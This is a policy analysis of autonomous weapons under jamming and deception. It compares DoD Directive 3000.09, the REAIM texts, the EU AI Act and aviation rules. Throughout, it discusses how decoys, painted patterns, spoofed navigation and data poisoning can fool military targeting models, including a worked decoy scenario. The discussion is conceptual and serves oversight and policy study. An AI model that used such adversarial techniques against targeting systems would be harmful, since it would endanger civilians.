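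The technical difference between following a target the pilot chose and selecting a new one is small. Suppose a marked truck passes behind a barn and a truck comes out on the other side. If the software checks that it is the same truck, it is still following the pilot's choice. If the software accepts any truck, it has selected a target without the pilot's permission. Tests of terminal guidance should therefore include moments when the target disappears and something similar takes its place.

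The software may sometimes be better than the pilot at resisting deception. A summary of the CSIS report, reproduced by Low (2025), claims that AI counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It also gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. If this is right, removing the person could sometimes reduce mistaken attacks. But the summary gives no error rate for decoys, and it says the models need constant new battlefield data as the enemy changes its methods.

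### Cables that keep the operator connected

Both sides in Ukraine also use fibre-optic drones, which resist jamming without needing more autonomy. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio link to jam. According to the Atlantic Council, such drones can strike targets more than 30 kilometres away and give the pilot a very clear picture.

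The Atlantic Council says Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region untenable over seven months of fighting, before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. It bases this partly on a count of strike videos, a disproportionate share of which came from Kursk. Russian war bloggers published the videos and had little reason to publish failures, so the count indicates where the drones were used but not how often they hit their targets.

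Cables also have drawbacks. ThePrint mentions terrain, debris and gunfire as hazards. CEPA, a think tank, quotes the weapons researcher Roy Gardiner as saying that fibre-optic drones are bigger and more expensive than radio-controlled ones. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter describes radio-controlled drones as more versatile and much easier to replace. Defenders are also adapting, and one Ukrainian unit claims to detect fibre-optic drones by radar from several kilometres away and send other drones to intercept them.

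Even so, the cable shows in practice that jamming does not have to force armies to give up live control. Its main limit is reach. A 30-kilometre cable is long enough for much of the front in Ukraine, but not for an aircraft that has to cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean, the case that worries Horowitz. A good decoy can also still fool the pilot, though a clear picture until impact gives the pilot a better chance of spotting one.

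### The US rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 addressed jammed links. Paragraph 4.c.(1) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

The rule let a drone finish an attack on a truck that its operator had already selected. It did not ban drones that choose new targets, but a service needed approval from senior officials before fielding any weapon the rule did not cover.

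It was also the closest the directive has come to a testable requirement. It specified the interference (degraded or lost communications), the measure (whether the weapon engages a target nobody selected) and how often that was allowed (never). A tester could jam the drone's communications, put an unselected truck in its path and check whether the drone attacked it. The department would still have had to specify how many trials to run and how weak a signal counts as "degraded".

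The 2023 text has no equivalent clause. It does contain two provisions that cover part of the same ground.

| After the link fails | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The drone continues towards a truck that an operator selected | Allowed | Allowed |
| The drone selects a different truck | The design of a semi-autonomous drone must prevent this | No specific rule, but a drone with an autonomous mode needs senior review unless another exemption applies |
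| The drone cannot finish within its limits | It must stop or "seek" operator input; the only limit named is time | It must stop or "obtain" operator input; the limits include time and area |

Changing "seek" to "obtain" in the last row makes the newer text stricter. A jammed drone can seek its operator's input indefinitely without receiving any. If it has to obtain that input before continuing, it must stop. But this provision applies only to a weapon that cannot complete the engagement within its limits, so a drone that loses its link while it still has time left and is inside the permitted area does not have to stop.

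The deletion matters in the middle row. The Department of Defense now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous. This rules out the exemption for a drone designed to choose new targets after losing the link. It is less clear that it does so for a drone that chooses new targets by accident, for example because its tracker jumps from one truck to another. The old rule required designers to prevent that outcome, whereas the new text covers it only through the general duty to minimise failures.

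The 2012 and 2023 versions both let a semi-autonomous weapon engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but only the 2023 version defines the phrase. Its definition covers a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank. Under the 2012 rule, a developer could have argued that an operator who selected "enemy trucks" had selected every truck the drone later found.

No official explanation for the deletion appears to be public. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone), describes the core of the policy as unchanged. In January 2023 Horowitz, then in office, called the revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). An official explained to Human Rights Watch (2023) and other groups why the word "control" was removed from the robustness clause, but that is a different passage.

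Outside analysts also passed over the lost rule. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotates the new version line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) without mentioning it. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, sees greater clarity rather than a change of substance. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, suspects an effort to speed up deployment but does not cite this clause as evidence.

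Horowitz's 2025 article comes closest to an explanation. It mentions electronic warfare in Ukraine among the reasons the directive needed an update, but does not connect this to the clause. The drafters may have wanted to allow drones that keep fighting when jammed, or they may have thought the clause redundant, since a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous by definition and comes under the review process anyway. The second explanation fits the text at least as well as the first.

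Jamming also affects weapons that are exempt from the senior reviews. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons only if they protected a crewed base or vehicle. Scharre explains that this ensured people were close enough to shut them down by hand. Since 2023, the exemption has also covered networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The person supervising these weapons may depend entirely on a communications link that an enemy can jam.

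The directive partly answers this argument by requiring that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon even after jamming causes a failure. On a literal reading, a weapon that nobody can stop once its link is jammed is not operator-supervised and should lose its exemption. The department could make this explicit by requiring such weapons to cease fire when the supervisor's link fails, but a ship's defences would then stop working just when an attacker had started jamming.

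### Control without a live connection

Horowitz replies that a person can decide before launch. He describes a future air-to-air missile that a pilot fires where communications are blocked. The missile switches on its seeker, finds a target with image recognition and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. In his view, a commander authorised the use of force and a pilot decided to launch, so people exercised judgment twice. He would prefer officials to stop using the word "loop", because it implies continuous supervision that even today's guided missiles do not have.

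The strength of Horowitz's reply is that jamming cannot undo a decision someone has already made. How much this matters depends on what the person decided. A pilot who sees a particular bomber and fires at it has made a judgment about that target. But Horowitz also imagines uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers wherever they find them on a mission. In that case, the commander has approved a category of target and software chooses within it, so a convincing decoy has far more opportunity to mislead the weapon.

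Limits on area and time reduce that opportunity, and they keep working when the link fails. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as ruling out weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Time limits are more dependable against electronic attack, because a simple onboard clock needs no outside signal, whereas false navigation signals can defeat a limit on area. A drone that must stop attacking after ten minutes will do so even if its navigation system gives the wrong position.

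A weapon can also abort when it loses contact. This rule is the safest for bystanders, but it also helps the enemy most, because a jammer can then stop every attack within range. Aborting can also be dangerous, since a small attack drone may not have enough battery to return, and if it lands intact the enemy can study its software to find out what deceives it.

Most of these replies treat human control as broader than a live connection. So do British policy and the ICRC's proposal, neither of which requires a live link in every case. The jamming argument has little force against such rules. It is a serious objection to the French category of SALIA, in which a person must be able to retake control as a last resort, because an enemy can prevent this by jamming the link.

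Human Rights Watch would not accept all of this as control, because a commander who cannot stop a weapon lacks the physical part of control. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much can go wrong in the time that remains. Very little can go wrong with a drone four seconds from hitting a truck, but a great deal can with one that can search for another hour.

Even Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, and he finds this reasonable given their destructive power. Communications could also fail in a nuclear war, but the United States accepts that risk because an unauthorised launch would be worse than a failure to launch. The jamming argument's third premise, that armed forces must sometimes attack without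 a link, therefore has to be weighed against the harm a wrong attack could do.

Horowitz also expects autonomous weapons to work best in "cleaner" environments and thinks an autonomous tank would need considerable human oversight. This limits how far the war in Ukraine supports his case, because land battlefields can combine heavy jamming with villages, wrecks, civilian cars and decoys. A drone may therefore lose contact with its operator where it most needs human oversight.

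### One jammed mission with a decoy

In a hypothetical mission, the enemy uses both deception and jamming. An operator searches a village by live video for an enemy truck. The enemy has parked a dummy truck beside an occupied house. The operator marks a target, and then a jammer cuts the link.

Suppose this happens 100 times. The operator has marked the real truck in 90 cases and the dummy in 10. The software follows the marked object until impact 80 per cent of the time and otherwise loses it. If it then looks for a new target, it is equally likely to hit the real truck or the dummy. The last row of the table shows the same missions with an intact cable instead of a radio link, on the assumption that the cable pilot hits no more often than the software but recognises half of the dummies in time to turn away.

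| What the drone does | Real trucks hit | Dummies hit beside the house | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborts when the link fails | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Continues to the marked object, and aborts if it loses it | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Continues, and chooses a new target if it loses the marked one | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Stays under the pilot's control by cable | 72 | 4 | 24 |

Compared with aborting, continuing hits nine trucks for every strike beside the house. Allowing the drone to choose a new target hits ten more trucks but also adds ten strikes beside the house, a much worse ratio. The enemy can worsen it further by setting out dummies. If there are enough that the software picks one nine times out of ten, choosing a new target adds only 2 hits on trucks and 18 on dummies, even if the operators mark targets as well as before.

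The table doesn't show whether 72 trucks justify eight strikes beside a house, which is a question of proportionality. A commander might reasonably allow all three responses in an empty field, where a strike on a dummy wastes only a drone. The commander can also set the response before launch, so a service doesn't need the same rule for every mission.

The three responses also give the enemy different reasons to jam. If drones abort, jamming protects every truck. If they continue to the marked object, jamming helps the enemy much less, because the software completes most of the attacks. If they choose new targets, the enemy can use jamming as part of the deception by waiting until its trucks are under cover and only the dummies are in view, then cutting the link. The drones then start searching when the operator can no longer stop them.

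## The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Each government decides what its drones do when they lose contact with an operator and how much deception they must withstand. Since 2023, two non-binding initiatives have tried to get governments to follow common principles. The United States led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both initiatives cover military AI in general, including weapons.

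### What the declaration asks of governments

The US State Department announced the declaration on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and released a revised version that November. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the revised text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration, and the commentary's stated aim is to promote it.

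Three of its ten measures are the most relevant to deception:

- States should ensure that military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that developers design it for them.
- They should ensure "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of its safety, security and effectiveness, "within their well-defined uses and across their entire life-cycles".
- They should have safeguards against failures, such as "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and a way to disengage or switch off a system in use that behaves in unintended ways.

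These measures closely follow the US ethical principles of 2020, but the declaration does not mention jamming, spoofing, decoys or adversarial attacks. Directive 3000.09 names all four, and the Department of Defense had revised it only three weeks before the February announcement. The declaration's introduction says states should minimise "unintended bias and accidents", and the closest it comes to hostile interference is the word "security" in the measure on testing. A state could test a drone in fog and dust, but never against a team acting as the enemy, and still claim to have followed the declaration.

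The safeguards do not have to involve a person either. Steene and Jenks give the example of AI that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong. AI suits this task because it can react much faster than people. This works well on a launch range, where an enemy is unlikely to send false navigation signals. In war, such signals could deceive the monitor along with the drone.

### The changes between February and November 2023

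The February version had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The revision weakened several of them.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States keep "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
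| Switching a system off | States "design and engineer" systems that can disengage or be deactivated | Disengaging is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Openness | States publish their principles | States publicise their commitment and release "appropriate information" on how they carry it out |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

The first two changes removed the declaration's most explicit wording on human control, although both versions expect trained users to make "context-informed" judgments. Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletions. The softer text may have been easier to endorse. A law journal note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), reported on 30 October that no endorsing states had been announced. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. But governments may only have needed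 more time to decide.

The November wording on the off switch is not necessarily worse for civilians than the February wording, which would have made it hard to justify a munition that nobody can stop after launch. A state could now argue that a two-minute flight time is a sufficient safeguard for such a munition, and jamming would not remove that limit.

According to Wang in the South China Morning Post, 45 countries had joined by mid-November, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted a meeting at which endorsing states planned three working groups.

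The Political Declaration process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. These changes probably matter more to other endorsers than to American forces, whose testing duties come from Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 test manual. A smaller country that had hoped to learn testing methods from the working groups has lost its main source of help.

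### Three summits, three texts

REAIM has produced a document at each of its summits, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Text | Hostile interference | The human role | Endorsing governments | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | None named | "Human oversight" | 57 | Russia, India, Israel, Brazil, South Africa |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "Enhanced cyber security" | "Human judgement and control over the use of force" | 61 | China, Russia |
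| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Cyber threats, data poisoning, "adversarial manipulation" | Decision aids "should support, not replace" human judgement | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |

The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action. The count of 57 comes from the law journal note, while a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, gave more than 60. The 2024 figure is from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The organisers did not invite Russia in 2023 or, according to The Korea Times (2024), in 2024.

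In the Call to Action, governments at REAIM (2023) warned that "premature adoption without sufficient research, testing and assurance may result in inadvertent harm", and that adopting AI too late could be a military disadvantage. They called for human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Scharre's third premise is that a person would notice the machine's error or limit the damage, and few documents on military AI describe its weakness so openly. But the governments did not mention that an enemy might cause the error.

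The Blueprint from REAIM (2024) lists "rigorous testing and evaluation" and "enhanced cyber security" as possible measures, but governments committed only to "further discussions" about developing such measures. The Blueprint lists electronic warfare as a use of AI that deserves attention, but does not list it as something AI must withstand.

The Pathways to Action, from REAIM (2026), is much more specific. It describes cyber threats and "adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs" as "critical to consider". It invites governments to strengthen measures against "data compromise, poisoning or other manipulation", to update risk assessments as "threat landscapes evolve", and to support research on robustness. It does not name decoys, jamming or false navigation signals. Painting a truck to change the label a model gives it probably counts as manipulating the model's output, but a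 government could reply that nobody touched the data or the model.

The wording on human control became weaker even as the wording on interference became stronger. The 2026 text has no equivalent of the Blueprint's phrase about "control over the use of force". Its sentence on not replacing human judgement covers decision aids, so it does not clearly apply to a drone that attacks by itself. For other systems, the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" to factors such as the operational context, training and fatigue. Governments did not add the enemy's ability to deceive the system to that list. If they had regarded deception as a main reason for human control, they would more likely have strengthened the wording on both.

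### Why fewer governments signed in 2026

Of the 85 countries that attended the A Coruña summit, 35 endorsed the text there. News Ghana's *Ghana Joins Military AI Governance Framework at Spain Summit* lists them, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45 as Japan, Australia, Kenya and others joined.

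Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised the organisers, said some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Because both factors contributed, the fall from 61 does not measure how much the stronger wording reduced support.

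The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Every government might prefer that all accept limits, but none wants to limit its own forces if its rivals do not limit theirs.

The comparison does not fit protection against decoys very well. Suppose an army has 1,000 attack drones, and enemy decoys would draw off 400 of them. Three more months of testing and retraining would cut that to 100, so 900 drones would reach real targets instead of 600. The army gains from this whether or not its rival does the same, unless it needs the drones sooner.

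The dilemma does arise for errors that harm civilians. To stop a drone from attacking buses that an enemy has made to look like military trucks, developers may have to make it hold fire more often. The drone's owner then misses some military targets, while most of the benefit goes to the people on the buses. A government may accept that loss more readily if its rivals accept it too. A common standard would therefore be most useful for attacks on the wrong object, but the 2026 text does not distinguish these attacks from missed targets.

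### Nuclear weapons and the General Assembly

The United States dropped a clause on nuclear weapons from its declaration, but the clause returned in the 2024 Blueprint. According to Just Security, it was the main reason China refused to endorse the Blueprint. The 2026 text does not mention nuclear weapons, but China still did not endorse it. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese analyst, Jin, who attributes this partly to vague principles such as "responsible use".

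Two months after the Seoul summit, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment is narrower than the clause China had rejected, which covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The Soviet warning system that falsely reported five missiles in 1983 was informing such a decision. If an enemy or a fault caused an AI system to issue a similar warning today, a president who believed it and ordered a launch would still have made the decision, so the Chinese-American wording offers little protection against deception.

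The UN General Assembly came closer to connecting vulnerability to deception with human control in resolution 80/23. The resolution warned that intrusion and biases could produce misleading outputs and lead to "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons", then urged more countries to declare that people will keep control. The order of the paragraphs suggests that human control is the remedy for intrusion, but the resolution does not state this explicitly. Mexico introduced the resolution, and no nuclear-armed state supported it.

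The Assembly has also adopted two resolutions on military AI in general. The hosts of the 2024 summit proposed resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Resolution 80/58, adopted in 2025, scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva for June 2026. The United States supported the first resolution but voted against the second in committee. It objected to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", and said settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

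REAIM has its own expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands set up after the first summit. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, appeared in September 2025 with recommendations for states, armed forces and industry. Its central idea is that developers should build responsibility into a system from the earliest planning, rather than add it at the end. This approach suits data poisoning, which is much easier to prevent while a developer is collecting the data than to find afterwards. The Pathways to Action mentions the report, and HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* describes this as a direct contribution to policy. The governments adopted the phrase "responsible by design", but they only took "note" of the report, which does not commit them to its recommendations.

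### Whether endorsement changes anything

Supporters argue that norms come before rules. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, sees value in norms that discourage bad behaviour in the meantime, because a binding agreement may not come soon, if ever. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn add that the summits connect UN diplomats, who tend to discuss restrictions, with armed forces that want to know how to use AI safely. Horowitz and Kahn would like REAIM to take over the training and other help that the declaration once offered.

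The three summit texts give this defence some support. In three years, governments went from not mentioning hostile interference to naming data poisoning. An official who wants money for adversarial tests can now cite a document that the government has endorsed, which is a small advantage in a budget dispute.

Critics reply that a government can sign without changing anything. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the commitments in the February declaration among the weakest that any state had proposed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed the declaration as a signal but considered it an insufficient response to the risks. RSIS is sympathetic to the summits but points out that the Blueprint came without implementation guidance, an institution or funding.

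States could answer the critics by showing that endorsing a text led them to change a test, publish a standard or report on what they had done. Public accounts of the two initiatives describe meetings, working groups and training, but none of these results. Britain is the most promising case, because it endorsed the declaration in 2023 and issued JSP 936, which includes rules on misleading inputs, a year later. But the ministry based JSP 936 on its own 2022 principles, which predate the declaration. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson were still urging the British government to make testing mandatory.

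The influence seems to have run mostly from national policy to the international texts. The declaration repeats principles that the Pentagon had adopted three years earlier, and the 2026 text recommends appointing senior officers for responsible AI, as Britain had already done. A voluntary text can spread such practices to governments that lack them, but the effect would appear in countries that publish very little about their weapons tests, and some may have improved their tests without announcing it.

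### The two initiatives and the five questions

| Question | Political Declaration, November 2023 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which interference? | None named | Cyber threats, data poisoning and manipulation of data, models and outputs |
| Which measure? | None, beyond "safety, security, and effectiveness" | None, beyond "reliability, security, and resilience" |
| What level? | None | Requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks" |
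| Which test? | Testing within defined uses and throughout a system's life | Testing for defined uses, with no number of trials or mock attacker |
| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | The state's own defence personnel, with no stated consequence for failing a test | Certification "where appropriate", with no stated consequence |

Neither text would block a weapon that an enemy can easily fool. An endorsing government could, however, fail to report. The declaration commits it to release information on implementation, and the 2026 text invites it to share its methods for assessing risk, as far as national security allows. Neither specifies what a report should contain.

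Kenya will host the fourth summit in April 2027, according to TechCabal's *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (2026). The organisers could ask each endorsing government there whether a red team tried to deceive its systems before it fielded them, whether it set a maximum rate of wrong engagements beforehand, and whether a failed test has ever delayed or stopped a weapon. A government could answer without revealing which patterns fool its drones, and the others would at least see if it declined to answer.

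## Civilian AI rules as a benchmark, and the limits of treating deception as cybersecurity

A government that endorses the REAIM texts faces no penalty if it fields a weapon that any decoy can fool. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that sells a high-risk AI system there will risk a fine if the system is too easy to attack, though not before December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include tools for screening job applicants and safety components of certain products. The Act does not cover weapons, but it is a useful benchmark because a law about civilian products involved less need for secrecy or for consensus between rivals, either of which could explain the vague wording in military policy.

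### What Article 15 requires

The main provision, on the European Commission's *Article 15* web page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, and must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance".

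The EU AI Act uses "robustness" mainly for accidents and "cybersecurity" for attacks. Machine-learning researchers divide the subject differently. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues use "robustness" for both, and distinguish natural robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data, from adversarial robustness. They find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and want its terms to match the research more closely.

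Where appropriate, the safeguards must address five kinds of weakness or attack:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which corrupts pre-trained components that a developer builds into a new model;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake";
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Few military texts are this specific. The US test manual has a comparable list, but Directive 3000.09 mentions only "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and NATO's principles name no technique.

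Like the military texts, the Act does not set the level of resilience a system must reach. If a printed pattern made a road authority's traffic management camera miss 1 lorry in 20, Article 15 would not settle whether that was acceptable. A company can always argue that its system is "as resilient as possible", even though that wording sounds stricter than the "acceptable levels" in the US directive. Providers choose their own accuracy metrics and must declare them in the instructions for use. The Commission only has to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

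### A duty postponed because its standards were late

The EU expects technical standards to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, and it listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to show that it doesn't.

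The high-risk duties were to start applying on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation gives the delayed standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. A duty to reach an "appropriate level" had been law for two years, but the legislators accepted that companies could not reasonably be held to it without something more exact.

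The delay also lets companies avoid the duty for older systems. A company that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems have until August 2030 to comply.

The standard that matters most for deception, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It supports the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The two bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), listed it as under development, along with the standards on risk management and human oversight. The standard on quality management had been published.

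Unlike Article 15, the draft has clauses on adversarial testing, red-team testing, what the attacker is assumed to know, acceptance criteria, and events that trigger new tests during a system's life. The military texts most often omit these parts of a requirement.

| Question | Article 15 | The draft standard of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which interference? | Five kinds of weakness or attack | The same five, with ordinary hacking left to other standards |
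| Which measure? | The provider's accuracy metrics, with none for resistance to attack | Whether a safeguard achieves its goal for a given vulnerability |
| What level? | "Appropriate" | Acceptance criteria, for an "appropriate" level of resilience |
| Which test? | None, though the Commission must encourage benchmarks | Adversarial and red-team tests, with assumptions about the attacker's knowledge |
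| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | Often the provider, with fines or withdrawal from the market if an authority finds a breach | The same, because the standard is only a way to comply with the Act |

The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation. CEN-CENELEC states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which no standard could do.

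In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up standards development. It allows a standard to skip its final vote if the consultation goes well, with comments from that consultation held over for the next version. If the cybersecurity draft takes this route and a reviewer notices that its tests omit printed patterns, the first edition could still be published with that gap.

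The Act requires outside assessment less often than its reputation suggests. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an independent assessment body. Some manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI can also avoid outside assessment by applying the standards in full. Many providers therefore assess their own systems, as armed services often do, but they know that an authority can later demand the documentation.

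### Why the Act does not cover weapons

*Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the EU AI Act, excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity.

The exemption depends on the word "exclusively". A detector built only for attack drones is outside the Act, but if the manufacturer also sells it for managing road traffic, the civilian version may have to meet Article 15 while the military version does not. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for exempt purposes, but under the legal text it depends on how a system is sold and used. A drone designed for an army and later bought by a police force could therefore come under the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns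 that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that other laws may narrow the exception.

The EU explained its reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory statements that precede a law's articles. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, defence policy is subject to public international law, which is therefore "the more appropriate legal framework". This is a reasonable division of powers because EU countries have kept control of national security, but it is less convincing as a way of protecting people from deceived weapons. International humanitarian law has rules on whom an army may attack but no test for evasion, and the Geneva talks dropped even the reference to reliability in September 2026.

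### Harder evidence in aviation

Unlike Article 15, European certification rules for airliners set a numerical target. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers could not show this by testing alone, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. They therefore combine tests with redundant equipment, analysis of how each part can fail, and strict control over how engineers develop the software.

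Machine learning fits this system badly because nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this problem in 2024 guidance that asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and quantify how far good test results will carry over to new data. It also asks them to identify security threats specific to AI that could affect safety. The guidance is not binding, and it covers systems that assist or work with a person, not those that act alone.

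For a weapon, the most useful part is the requirement for a quantified argument, which an applicant cannot meet by writing that performance is "appropriate". But the billion-to-one figure concerns unintentional failures. An engineer can learn little from data on ordinary runway approaches about the effect of a pattern painted beside the runway to mislead a landing camera.

Aviation is also an example of how to bring AI rules into a field with its own regulators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary on the amended law, explains that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the EU writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Aviation keeps its existing authorities and certification procedures. A defence ministry could do the same with weapons, starting from the civilian requirements and having its own officials check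 compliance.

### How a product security rule could displace a deception test

The AI Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76* lists "adversarial attacks" and data poisoning among cyberattacks, alongside attacks on the underlying computer systems. The classification has practical consequences because another EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets general security requirements for products with digital elements, such as cameras and routers.

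The two laws fit together in four steps:

1. A high-risk AI system that is also a digital product has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. If it meets that law's conditions, it is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The 2026 regulation wrote this rule into the AI Act as well.
3. The duties on accuracy and robustness remain, as Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* shows in its copy of the Cyber Resilience Act.
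4. But Article 15 puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, not under robustness.

A company could therefore settle the question of painted patterns through a product security assessment, which usually deals with passwords, updates and open ports. But the European Commission's *Recital 77* states that the assessment "should consider" data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Under the 2026 regulation, this shortcut works only in so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15, so a declaration that dealt only with passwords would not be enough.

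The shortcut is therefore sound in principle, but it works only if the assessor knows that a sticker can be a cyberattack. A court might also treat a painted lorry as an "inconsistency" in the environment, in which case the robustness duty would apply after all. CEN-CENELEC's draft avoids the confusion by covering only weaknesses specific to AI and leaving ordinary computer security to other standards. An assessor who uses the draft can't count good encryption as evidence that a system resists evasion.

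### What security controls do against a painted truck

A painted pattern reaches the model through the camera, so there is no intrusion for a security control to block.

| Control | What it helps to stop | Its effect on a painted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | A hacker who wants to alter the model or its training data | None |
| Encryption | Theft of the model, or interception of an operator's commands | Indirect, because a secret model makes an effective pattern harder to design |
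| Digital signatures | Forged commands, updates or navigation signals | None, because light from a truck carries no signature |
| Patching | A known flaw in the code | None, unless the update includes a retrained model |
| Monitoring | Unusual access or changes to files | Little, if the model gives the wrong label with high confidence |

Cybersecurity measures can stop some spoofing and data poisoning, but not all of it. A receiver can check the signature on a protected navigation signal and reject a forgery, although an enemy may still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. There is no equivalent check for the scene in front of a camera. Similarly, access control stops an intruder from relabelling a contractor's images, but it does not stop an army from staging scenes for the other side's cameras to record.

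The difference is clearest in patching. When programmers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually trace it to particular lines, rewrite them and confirm the fix. A classifier that labels a striped truck as a fence has no faulty line to rewrite, because the error comes from the same millions of numbers that produce its correct answers. Retraining the model can cause new errors, as with the civilian lorries under tarpaulins.

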